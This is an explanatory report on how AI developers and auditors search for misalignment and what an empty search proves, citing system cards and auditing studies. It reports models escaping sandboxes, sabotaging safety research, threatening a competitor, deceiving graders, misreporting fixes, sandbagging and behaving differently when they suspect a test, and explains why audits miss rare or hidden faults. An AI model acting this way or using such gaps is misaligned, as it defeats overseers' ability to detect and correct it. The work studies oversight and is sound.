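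Anthropic has since built tests for the kind of failure it had previously overlooked. It tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model's actions. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The large differences between models suggest that the test detects this fault well, but they provide little evidence about faults it wasn't designed to find.

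In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, also describes longer testing periods with more evaluation methods, some of them new. Her comments are the clearest sign that a developer has recently increased its effort, but they don't show by how much because they don't include how long testing took before and after the change.

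Release dates give a rough idea of the testing schedule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, 15 weekdays later. If Opus 5.5 received 20 business days of testing, the work must have begun before Mythos 5.1 was out, and the same specialists may have had to divide their time between the two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release on 9 November, seven weeks after Opus 5.5. That gap is consistent with a longer testing period but doesn't prove there was one.

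More testing doesn't necessarily make the final decision more predictable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then relies on "vibes" to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. Still, a company that works this way could double its search effort without telling anyone what result would change its decision.

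### How much time outside evaluators get

Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each reportedly had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. That would be at most about a quarter of the 20 business days in the EU code's example, and would leave little time to investigate an odd result.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes what outside evaluators did but not how long they had. In one set of tests, evaluators checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. They received two unreleased versions, and most of their results came from the earlier one. They found no sabotage when the model started from scratch, but it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that was already under way. They warned that they had tried only a limited number of scenarios and hadn't tested other routes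 to harm.

Another evaluator, Andon Labs, put an earlier version in charge of a simulated vending-machine business, competing against other Claude models. The model turned one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then tried to dictate its prices by threatening to cut off its supplies. Anthropic had done little testing of its own in long competitive settings, so it called the test a valuable source of evidence and regretted that it couldn't give Andon Labs the final version.

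Which version evaluators test matters as much as how many days they spend testing it. In the sabotage tests, the earlier version of the model continued the sabotage in 12% of cases, compared with 7% for the later version. An evaluator could spend a month on an early version and still learn little about the model customers receive. But if evaluators have to wait for the final version, the developer will be close to launch and may be reluctant to give them a month.

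Developers can also leave an evaluator out altogether. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the AI Security Institute had no part in testing before release. METR did test that model, and Anthropic cites its findings on how far the model could automate AI research, which is a question about capability. Two months later, the institute was among the pre-release testers of Mythos 5.2, along with METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security. So an evaluator's access can change from one release to the next, and the EU code's requirement for "adequate" time matters only to evaluators that get access.

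### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, testing led OpenAI to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the shortcomings that CBS News reported. OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, revenue from a model it had already paid to train. Because it later released GPT-6.2 Astra, much of that revenue was probably delayed rather than lost.

The testing of GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month gives some idea of the effort that may have led to this decision. If OpenAI followed the same process, GPT-6.1 Astra went through an alignment evaluation before internal use, as well as a large simulation of coding tasks. But this is an inference from a different model, and it doesn't show how many hours or people the testing involved.

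Stricter standards may have mattered as much as deeper searching. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. A test result that OpenAI would have tolerated in June might therefore have stopped a release in September.

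OpenAI's decision does not prove that its search was thorough. A fairly short search will catch a model that often exceeds its instructions, but even a long one could miss a model that does so once in 100,000 tasks. OpenAI's willingness to act on the results still matters for a minimum search requirement, because making a company search harder achieves little if it ignores what it finds.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

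OpenAI's simulation used more than 54,000 tasks, and Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview involved about 2,300 investigations. These counts are hard to compare directly because each investigation usually contained many conversations and the two exercises had different purposes. Anthropic's investigators tried to provoke bad behaviour in invented scenarios, while OpenAI wanted to see what Astra would do with ordinary work. Adding Anthropic's 1,800 sandbox scenarios to either total would make that total harder to interpret.

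Staff hours seem like a more natural common unit, but a company has to decide which hours to count. Anthropic's "many hundreds" may or may not include the time engineers spent building the automated auditor, which the company can reuse for every later model. A company that builds good tools might report fewer hours for a better search.

It is also unclear which tests count as a search for misalignment. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations were meant to measure hacking skill, but they changed the company's view of its models' alignment. Developers might differ on whether to include such work in their misalignment totals.

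Developers also search before and after the period that a system card describes. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview continuously through the later stages of training, so the search has no obvious starting date. Staff then used the model internally for six weeks before its limited release, and monitoring of that use found the most serious problems. Counting the monitored use as searching adds 42 days to the one day spent on the dedicated check.

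Some findings appear only after release. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic now publishes such reports separately from its system cards, so a reader who checked only one release's card would miss part of the search.

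In one exercise, Anthropic used Petri, its open-source auditing tool, to run the same 362 investigations on each of several models, including an early version of Mythos Preview and models from other developers. Because the search effort was the same for each model, the results allow a fair comparison of how the models behaved in this test, but they don't show how hard each developer had searched its own model.

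## What does a search that finds nothing prove?

A search that finds no misalignment is evidence against misalignment. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would find misalignment if it were there. An empty result is strong evidence if the search catches 90% of misaligned models, but very weak evidence if it catches 5%. More hours of testing help only if they raise this probability, which they can't do for some kinds of misalignment.

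### Updating on an empty result

If 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, a search with a detection probability of 50% catches 50 of them. The other 950 models pass, and 50 of those are misaligned. A model that passes therefore has a 50 in 950 chance of being misaligned, or 5.3%, down from 10% before the search. With a detection probability of 90%, 10 of the 910 models that pass are misaligned, or 1.1%.

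In general, if p is the probability of misalignment before the search and d is the detection probability, the probability left after an empty search is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The numerator is the share of models that are misaligned and pass the search. The denominator is the share that pass, misaligned or not. The formula assumes that the search never flags an aligned model.

People disagree widely about p, the probability before the search that the model is misaligned. Someone who starts at 50% would still be at 9.1% after finding nothing in a search that catches 90% of misaligned models. But that search divides the odds of misalignment by ten whatever they were beforehand, so a regulator can assess how good a search was without first settling how likely the model was to be misaligned.

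The estimate of d can also be wrong. If a developer believed its search would catch 90% of misalignment and later learned the figure was 50%, the remaining probability of misalignment would rise from 1.1% to 5.3%, even though nobody had found anything new in the model. Something similar may explain why Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk after the incidents in its hacking tests.

A low probability of misalignment doesn't guarantee low risk, either. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on essentially every measure, yet thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Staff gave it more powerful tools than earlier models and checked on it less often, so its rare failures could do more damage.

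### Diminishing returns

The mathematician Bernard Koopman helped to found the theory of search during the Second World War, when the US Navy was hunting submarines. In its simplest form, the searcher looks at random, and each hour has the same chance of finding whatever the earlier hours missed. The detection probability after an effort E is then

d(E) = 1 − exp(−kE),

where k measures how quickly effort turns into detection. Suppose that 100 hours give a 50% chance of finding the fault, which makes k about 0.007 per hour. Another 100 hours have a 50% chance of finding it if the first 100 did not, so 200 hours give 75%. The first 100 hours add 50 percentage points to the detection probability, but the fourth 100 add only about 6.

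Alignment testers usually start with the most promising leads rather than searching at random, which makes returns fall faster than the curve implies. They also learn as they go, so a strange result can make later work more productive. The curve is a reasonable first guess, but its exact values aren't reliable.

### Why more effort may stop helping

The simple curve eventually reaches 100%, which is too generous. If a ship's sonar can't reach the bottom of a deep trench, the crew won't find a wreck there, however many times they sail over it. A limit of this kind adds a ceiling, c, to the formula:

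d(E) = c(1 − exp(−kE)).

The ceiling is the share of misalignment that the methods could find with unlimited effort. The table uses the same k as before and assumes a 10% chance of misalignment at the start.

| Hours | Detection, no ceiling | Misalignment left | Detection, 60% ceiling | Misalignment left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5.3% | 30% | 7.2% |
| 200 | 75% | 2.7% | 45% | 5.8% |
| 400 | 94% | 0.7% | 56% | 4.6% |
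| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60% | 4.3% |

With a 60% ceiling, a developer that has already spent 400 hours can gain only another 0.3 percentage points by searching forever, so it would do better to add a different method. If the second method also had a 60% ceiling and its blind spots were unrelated to the first's, the combined ceiling would be 84%, and unlimited effort would leave a 1.7% chance of misalignment. If both methods missed the same faults, the ceiling would stay at 60%.

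Different reviewers often share blind spots. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are small automation scripts. It used them anyway and added an unused line to its code declaring that it had used none. Its written output didn't mention a check, but Anthropic found signs in its internal activity that it was trying to fool a presumed grader. Ten reviewers who read only the model's text could all miss that motive. AI graders from the same family may also share assumptions, so agreement between two Anthropic models about a transcript is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated judges.

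Some situations, such as long working sessions, are also hard to recreate. The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview covered these sessions poorly, as did Anthropic's regular audits during training.

A search that finds nothing would prove even less if the model could deliberately hide its aims. To test this ability, Anthropic gave models a secret password and told them never to reveal it, even in their private reasoning. An AI investigator then tried to extract it in 50 investigations per model. No model kept the secret reliably over long conversations. Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't have concealed a consistent aim throughout the assessment, though it noted that putting the secret in the prompt might make it unrealistically hard to keep.

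### When the model suspects a test

A search could be less effective if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. This suspicion is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview by training an earlier version of the model to describe its internal activity in words. The descriptions can include invented details, but they suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model considered whether it was in a test without saying so.

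Awareness was less common when counted by turn (one response in a conversation). The model showed it in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In a sample of real coding work by Anthropic's staff, the model showed it in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. The tests evidently look different from ordinary work to the model, at least some of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the audits focus on high-stakes situations, and a model might be more suspicious in those even when they are real.

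Awareness of being tested did not seem to change the results much. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores on the scenarios that most often aroused suspicion. When researchers suppressed the relevant internal activity in an early version of the model, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. But stronger suppression made the model's outputs unusual, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect.

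How the awareness is spread across tests matters as much as how common it is. Suppose the model suspected a test in a random 29% of transcripts and behaved perfectly in all of those. The search would still find everything eventually, but it would need about 40% more transcripts, so k would fall and c would stay the same. If the model instead suspected every test for one kind of fault, the search would never find that fault, and c would fall. In Mythos Preview, awareness was especially common when the model faced shutdown or had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, which are among the situations a misalignment search most needs to cover.

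The problem seems to be growing. Transformer's September 2025 news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. This figure counts only what the model said, so it can't be compared directly with the 29%. Anthropic also found concerning hints of awareness in Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on behaviour, and described awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and not always stated. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

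### How many samples rare behaviour takes

Some misalignment is hard to find simply because it is rare. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction r of samples, the chance of not seeing it in n independent samples is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for n gives

n ≈ 3 / r.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 samples takes about 3,000 samples to find with 95% confidence. Conversely, a tester who sees nothing in 3,000 samples can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

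Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's internal use gives an idea of how rare the behaviour that matters can be. Anthropic saw attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model) and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. For example, early versions of the model occasionally inserted security flaws into software that staff had asked them to check for such flaws, then reported them as existing ones.

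By the rule of three, testers would need 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of completions, and 1.5 million for one that occurs in 0.0002%. The true rates were lower than these, so testers would need even more samples. With 100,000 samples, the chance of seeing the rarer behaviour even once would be at most 18%. Yet a behaviour that occurs in 0.0002% of completions would occur 2,000 times in a billion.

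The rule also assumes that somebody notices the behaviour whenever it occurs. If an automated monitor misses half the cases, the numbers double to 60,000 and 3 million.

Audit transcripts fall short of these conditions in other ways. They aren't independent, because many start from the same scenario. Anthropic's roughly 2,300 investigations of Mythos Preview used 1,150 scenarios. If none of those scenarios contained the trigger for a fault, generating another 100,000 conversations from them would be unlikely to reveal it. Even a random sample of 1,150 real situations would reliably include only the kinds of situation that make up at least 0.26% of use.

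Audit scenarios aren't a random sample, because auditors choose situations they hope will provoke bad behaviour. If a provocation raises the rate of a fault from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, then 300 samples give about the same chance of finding it as 300,000 would without the provocation. But this works only for triggers somebody has thought of. In internal use, Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for a task or when something had broken. In one case, a bug was blocking most of its commands, and a tester would have had to think of imitating that bug to recreate the situation.

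OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is closer to what the rule requires. If a behaviour never appeared in the simulation, and the tasks were independent and typical of future use, OpenAI could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 18,000 such tasks would produce it. That is useful evidence about how the model behaves when coding at OpenAI, but less useful evidence about how it would behave when managing a hospital's patient records.

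A model might exploit these numbers by deliberately misbehaving so rarely that a small test would miss the behavior, even though it would occur in a large deployment. Anthropic tested whether models could do this by asking them to take a harmless action 1% of the time, over 4,000 trials. Without help, Mythos Preview never took the action, though it should have done so about 40 times. It tended to reason that 1% was unlikely, so the answer should be no. When the researchers suggested a way to generate random choices, it took the action 18 times. The model therefore seems bad at acting at a chosen low rate unless somebody gives it a method. This is reassuring about planned deception, but most of the rare failures in Anthropic's internal use were reckless attempts to finish a task, which don't require this skill.

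### Forecasting behaviour from smaller samples

Testers can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. A query that produces a safe answer once may still have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous one. Testers can estimate that chance by running the query many times or, in some cases, calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities. They can then study how the highest chance of a dangerous answer in a sample of queries rises as the sample grows.

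Suppose the worst query in a set of 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in a set of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The method converts each probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and assumes that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. In this example, extending the line gives a predicted chance of about 5% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 13% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The extrapolation comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values.

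The researchers checked their forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 in tests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of their predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of set sizes, 72% were that close. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low could release a dangerous model.

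The method also worked on misaligned choices. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that cast a model as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. This case is harder to forecast but more useful, because it resembles a search that finds nothing. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

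The forecast assumes that the test queries contain the same mix of requests, in the same proportions, as real ones. It also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, and it is sensitive to chance because it relies on only ten points. The method could be impractical for long working sessions, because measuring a 1% chance takes hundreds of repetitions and each one might take a model several hours.

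Many low-risk queries may together carry a substantial risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.001% chance of producing a behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a related calculation of the chance of meeting at least one especially dangerous query. If 99.99% of queries fall below some danger threshold, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent queries exceeds it is also 63%.

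A tester still has to name a behaviour before measuring its probability, so the method can show how often a known fault will occur but not whether there are faults that nobody has imagined.

### When to stop searching

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which is automatically running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for bugs. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) asks how much assurance a fuzzing campaign gives if it finds no bugs, and when testers can safely stop with a reasonable remaining risk.

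One answer comes from ecology. A biologist who is still finding new species every hour has not finished surveying a forest. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next sample will be a new species at roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the total number of samples. *STADS* (2018) applies this to fuzzing by treating each new path through the program's code as a species. It also finds that judging by how long the most recent discoveries took is simpler but unreliable.

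Counting paths is useful because testers can keep finding new ones even when no input has crashed the program. If they counted only crashes and found none, the estimate would be zero from the first hour. An alignment team would likewise have to count every kind of behaviour it sees, including harmless ones. If 10,000 transcripts contained 20 kinds that had appeared only once, the chance that the next transcript would show a new kind would be about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The team might agree in advance to keep searching until that chance fell below 0.01%.

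A rule like this would be harder to game than a fixed number of hours in one respect, because a team that was still finding new kinds of behaviour couldn't stop when its time was up. But the rule assumes that the next sample comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which isn't true if the auditor changes its approach as it learns. The result also depends on how finely the team sorts behaviour, since a team that uses only five broad categories will soon stop finding new ones.

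The estimate also covers only what the current tests can find. When it approaches zero, the search has found nearly everything those tests can detect, but the team still doesn't know whether that is 95% or 20% of what there is to find.

### What a number of hours means

A developer could truthfully report 800 hours of searching and no sign of misalignment whether its search methods were strong or weak. Suppose the probability that the model is misaligned was 10% before the search. If the methods find half of the remaining misalignment every 100 hours, with no limit on how much they can eventually find, the probability falls to 0.04%. If they need all 800 hours to find half, it falls to 5.3%. If they work quickly but can find only 20% of misalignment, it falls to 8.2%.

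Search hours are more informative when the methods and the model stay the same, because doubling the hours can then only improve the search. Hours spent on different models aren't comparable in this way. If newer models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, 800 hours of searching will find less than it used to, and a minimum set in hours will become weaker even if nobody changes it. Better tools could have the opposite effect. To find out which is happening, a developer has to search models whose faults somebody already knows and count how many the search misses.

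## How does detection depend on effort when misalignment is planted?

When researchers plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it, the auditors' success depends heavily on what they can see, which tools they have and how the fault was planted. Extra searching time seems to matter less, though few experiments have measured its effect. In the clearest one, an additional hour improved the auditors' judgement only slightly, and the gain could have been due to chance.

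### How a blind auditing game works

In a blind auditing game, a red team trains a fault into a model without revealing it to the blue team, which searches the model and reports what it finds. Someone who knows the fault then grades the report, so misses can be identified, unlike in an ordinary search. Games that include benign models also measure false alarms.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) introduced the game for alignment audits. The red team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, the hidden objective of pleasing its reward model, the AI system that scores a chatbot's answers during training. The team invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. Haiku then exploited the other five without being trained to, which suggests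 that it had learned a general aim as well as 47 habits. The red team also trained Haiku never to admit why it behaved this way.

Four blue teams investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. After an open-ended period, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the invented mistakes. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

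In the best team, one researcher found the crucial documents after 90 minutes by using an interpretability tool to look for suspicious concepts inside the model. Anthropic later found that searching the training documents by meaning worked equally well. Access to the data therefore seems to have mattered more than a sophisticated tool or a long search. But the experiment involved only one model and four teams, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. The team without the data might also have been less skilled or unlucky.

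### Can Anthropic's usual audit catch a saboteur?

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, played the game with a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code. The saboteurs learned to harm the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two trained on mostly subtle examples, and one of them also trained on invented documents that supplied a motive. The third trained on examples meant to do as much damage as possible.

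There were also two benign models. One was the version of Sonnet 4.5 that the saboteurs were built from, and the other had additional training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.

Anthropic's internal version of Petri, an automated auditor, generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, which are short descriptions of what to try. Its settings matched those of a real audit. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models.

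He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic, and said he would try hard to block its broad deployment. He put the chance below 50% for each benign model, although one had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Some of the evidence was blatant. When the auditor asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that the problem was fixed.

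Without a human, the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The automated auditor's summary described clear sabotage by the most destructive model, and that model's scores were high. The summaries for the two subtler saboteurs didn't mention sabotage, and their scores looked much like those of the benign models.

The auditor almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but aggregating the results hid it. All five models also misbehaved in erratic ways unrelated to sabotage, so their average scores were already high. For example, if 10 out of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.03, which is too close to 3 to stand out. The written summaries obscured the important cases in a similar way. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those the auditor had rated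 as bizarre.

His two hours come to 24 minutes per model, excluding the computing time for the transcripts and the labour of building the automated auditor. Reading transcripts at random for 24 minutes would not have been enough, because he could easily have missed the most incriminating ones.

The saboteurs were also easier to catch because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide. Some wrote about their aims in their private reasoning. A model that sabotaged work only through what looked like honest mistakes might never produce an incriminating transcript. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues hadn't seen their automated agents do effectively. A saboteur that recognised tests and behaved well in them would be even harder to catch.

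### How much does three out of three prove?

A perfect score in such a small test is compatible with a fairly poor audit. If an audit has a probability d of catching each saboteur, and the three results are independent, the chance of catching all three is d³. Setting that chance at 5% gives

d = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37.

An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three in one game in 20. The result therefore supports a 95% lower bound of about 37% on the detection probability. The true figure may be much higher, but this game can't show that.

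If the detection rate were at its lower bound, a clean audit would be weak evidence against sabotage. It would reduce a prior probability of 10% only to about 6.6%. Raising the lower bound to 90% would take 29 catches in a row, and 95% would take 59.

Even the 37% bound is a little generous, because the three saboteurs weren't fully independent. They came from the same model and had similar training, so an audit that could catch one was more likely to catch the others. The bound also applies only to overt saboteurs like these.

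The evidence on false alarms is weaker. An audit that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would still clear both of two benign models about 5% of the time. The automated auditor working alone made one catch in three tries, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 91% for its detection rate, so the game's results are too few to estimate that rate with much precision.

### Which tools help an auditing agent?

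A larger set of test models makes it easier to compare methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other people normally. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

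In every run, the agent could write 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before it had to submit its guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table compares ordinary chat with several of the additions.

| Added tool | What it gives the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat with the target model | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target's continuations of many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
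| Scaffolded user sampling | The target's attempts to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target's answers when an AI has chosen their opening words | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Summaries of 50 earlier audit conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The target's answers after a change to its internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

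The three best tools are "scaffolded", meaning another AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts for the target at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

Scaffolded tools may have helped partly because the agent's token budget didn't count tool output, so the agent could see far more of the target's behaviour for the same nominal effort. But seeing more behaviour wasn't enough by itself. Petri had about 318 conversations with each target, and giving the agent summaries of the 50 most suspicious slightly lowered its success rate.

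The summaries seem to have distracted the agent. In runs where it read them, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in many it followed up on what Petri had flagged instead of exploring. The agent got better at noticing models that defer to users who are wrong, finding them in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

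Tools that examine a model's internal workings had mixed results. In one group of models, the agent spotted a bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16 when it used ordinary chat, and in eight when it used sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity down into recognisable concepts. In another case, the same kind of tool found concepts from competitive programming in a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, but the agent failed to work out what the model was doing. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool provides useful evidence but the agent can't turn it into the right hypothesis. They expect that better agents may narrow the gap.

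### How the training method changes the odds

The same hidden behaviour can be easy or hard to find depending on how researchers train it into a model. AuditBench trained half of its models on invented documents describing the behaviour and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. It then trained every model not to confess, either on examples of good evasive answers or with KTO, a method that also penalised confessions.

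The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. With scaffolded text completion, the agent found more than 80% of the behaviours learned from documents, perhaps because continuing a piece of text resembles training on documents. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group.

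This makes any single detection rate hard to interpret. A developer that tested its audit method only on models trained from documents might conclude that the method was excellent, then find that it added almost nothing on models trained another way. The large number of runs gives a precise success rate for these 14 behaviours, but 14 is still a small sample of the faults that a frontier model might have.

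### Does more time help?

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of time, though the fault was planted in research rather than in a model. A human expert carried out 10 AI safety experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors with AI assistance then examined the full records of individual experiments and recorded their suspicions after 30, 60 and 90 minutes.

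One measure of the auditors' performance is the chance that they would be more suspicious of a randomly chosen sabotaged experiment than of an honest one, which would be 50% if they guessed. It was 51% after 30 minutes, 56% after 60 and 59% after 90. The 95% interval for the overall change runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. The steady rise is consistent with time helping, but the extra time may have had no effect. The results also don't show how well auditors would do with a week.

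A longer game run by the UK's AI Security Institute was less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a blue team five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

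Bowman classified five models correctly in two hours, while the auditors in Taylor's game spent 240 person-hours and got three wrong. This was probably mainly because their task was harder. Taylor's red team tried to fool the auditors, even giving benign models odd behaviors to make them look misaligned, whereas Anthropic's saboteurs made no attempt to hide. Comparing hours across the two games would wrongly suggest that auditors do better when they spend less time.

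### More attempts

Starting new investigations may help more than extending one. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played the game with the reward-model objective. A single run succeeded 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Single runs often failed because the investigator fixed on an early hypothesis. With more time, it might only have pursued that hypothesis further, while a new run could start with a different one.

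The gain is smaller than independent runs would give. With a 13% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one run succeeded would be 43% for four independent runs and 75% for ten. The investigators probably shared some blind spots, or the agent that combined their work sometimes chose the wrong answer. The figures may also overstate the system's performance, since Anthropic used this game while developing it.

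Human auditors show a similar pattern. In the study of sabotaged research, individual auditors scored 21.9% on average for identifying what the saboteur had done, with half credit for partial answers. Taking the better answer from two auditors raised the score to 33.9%, and pooling all three to six audits of each experiment raised it to 47.0%. If each audit had an independent 21.9% chance of finding any given piece of sabotage, pooling them all would have raised the score to roughly two-thirds. Some of the sabotage was much harder to find than the rest, and 16 of the 33 pieces were not even partly identified by any auditor. This looks like the detection ceiling in the effort curve, at least for these auditors and methods.

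These pooled scores are also optimistic because they assume somebody can pick out the right answer. Each auditor could submit five guesses about an experiment, so a team of five might produce 25, most of them wrong. Checking them would take more time.

### Access and skill

Some kinds of access seem to help more than extra hours. In Anthropic's first game, the successful teams could see the training data and the unsuccessful one could not. In Taylor's game, permission to train the models let the blue team find the sandbagging model it had missed earlier. The team also had more hours, so the two effects can't be fully separated, but the new evidence came from training, where a single correct example was enough to make that model's performance jump.

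Access to a model's internal workings has helped less consistently. In AuditBench, tools that used this access improved results on the easiest models but slightly worsened them, on average, on models trained with KTO. Newer tools may use it better. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small add-on that trains a model to describe behaviours it has learned. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, against 53% with the next-best tool compared. In the corrected AuditBench results, scaffolded text completion succeeded 58% of the time, so the real lead may be smaller.

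The adapter also shows how a tool can shift effort from the audit to earlier preparation. Its developers trained it on nearly 600 models with known behaviours, and can now apply it quickly to new models derived from the same original. The hours recorded for one audit would exclude nearly all of that work. Taylor's blue team likewise prepared its methods before the 160 hours began.

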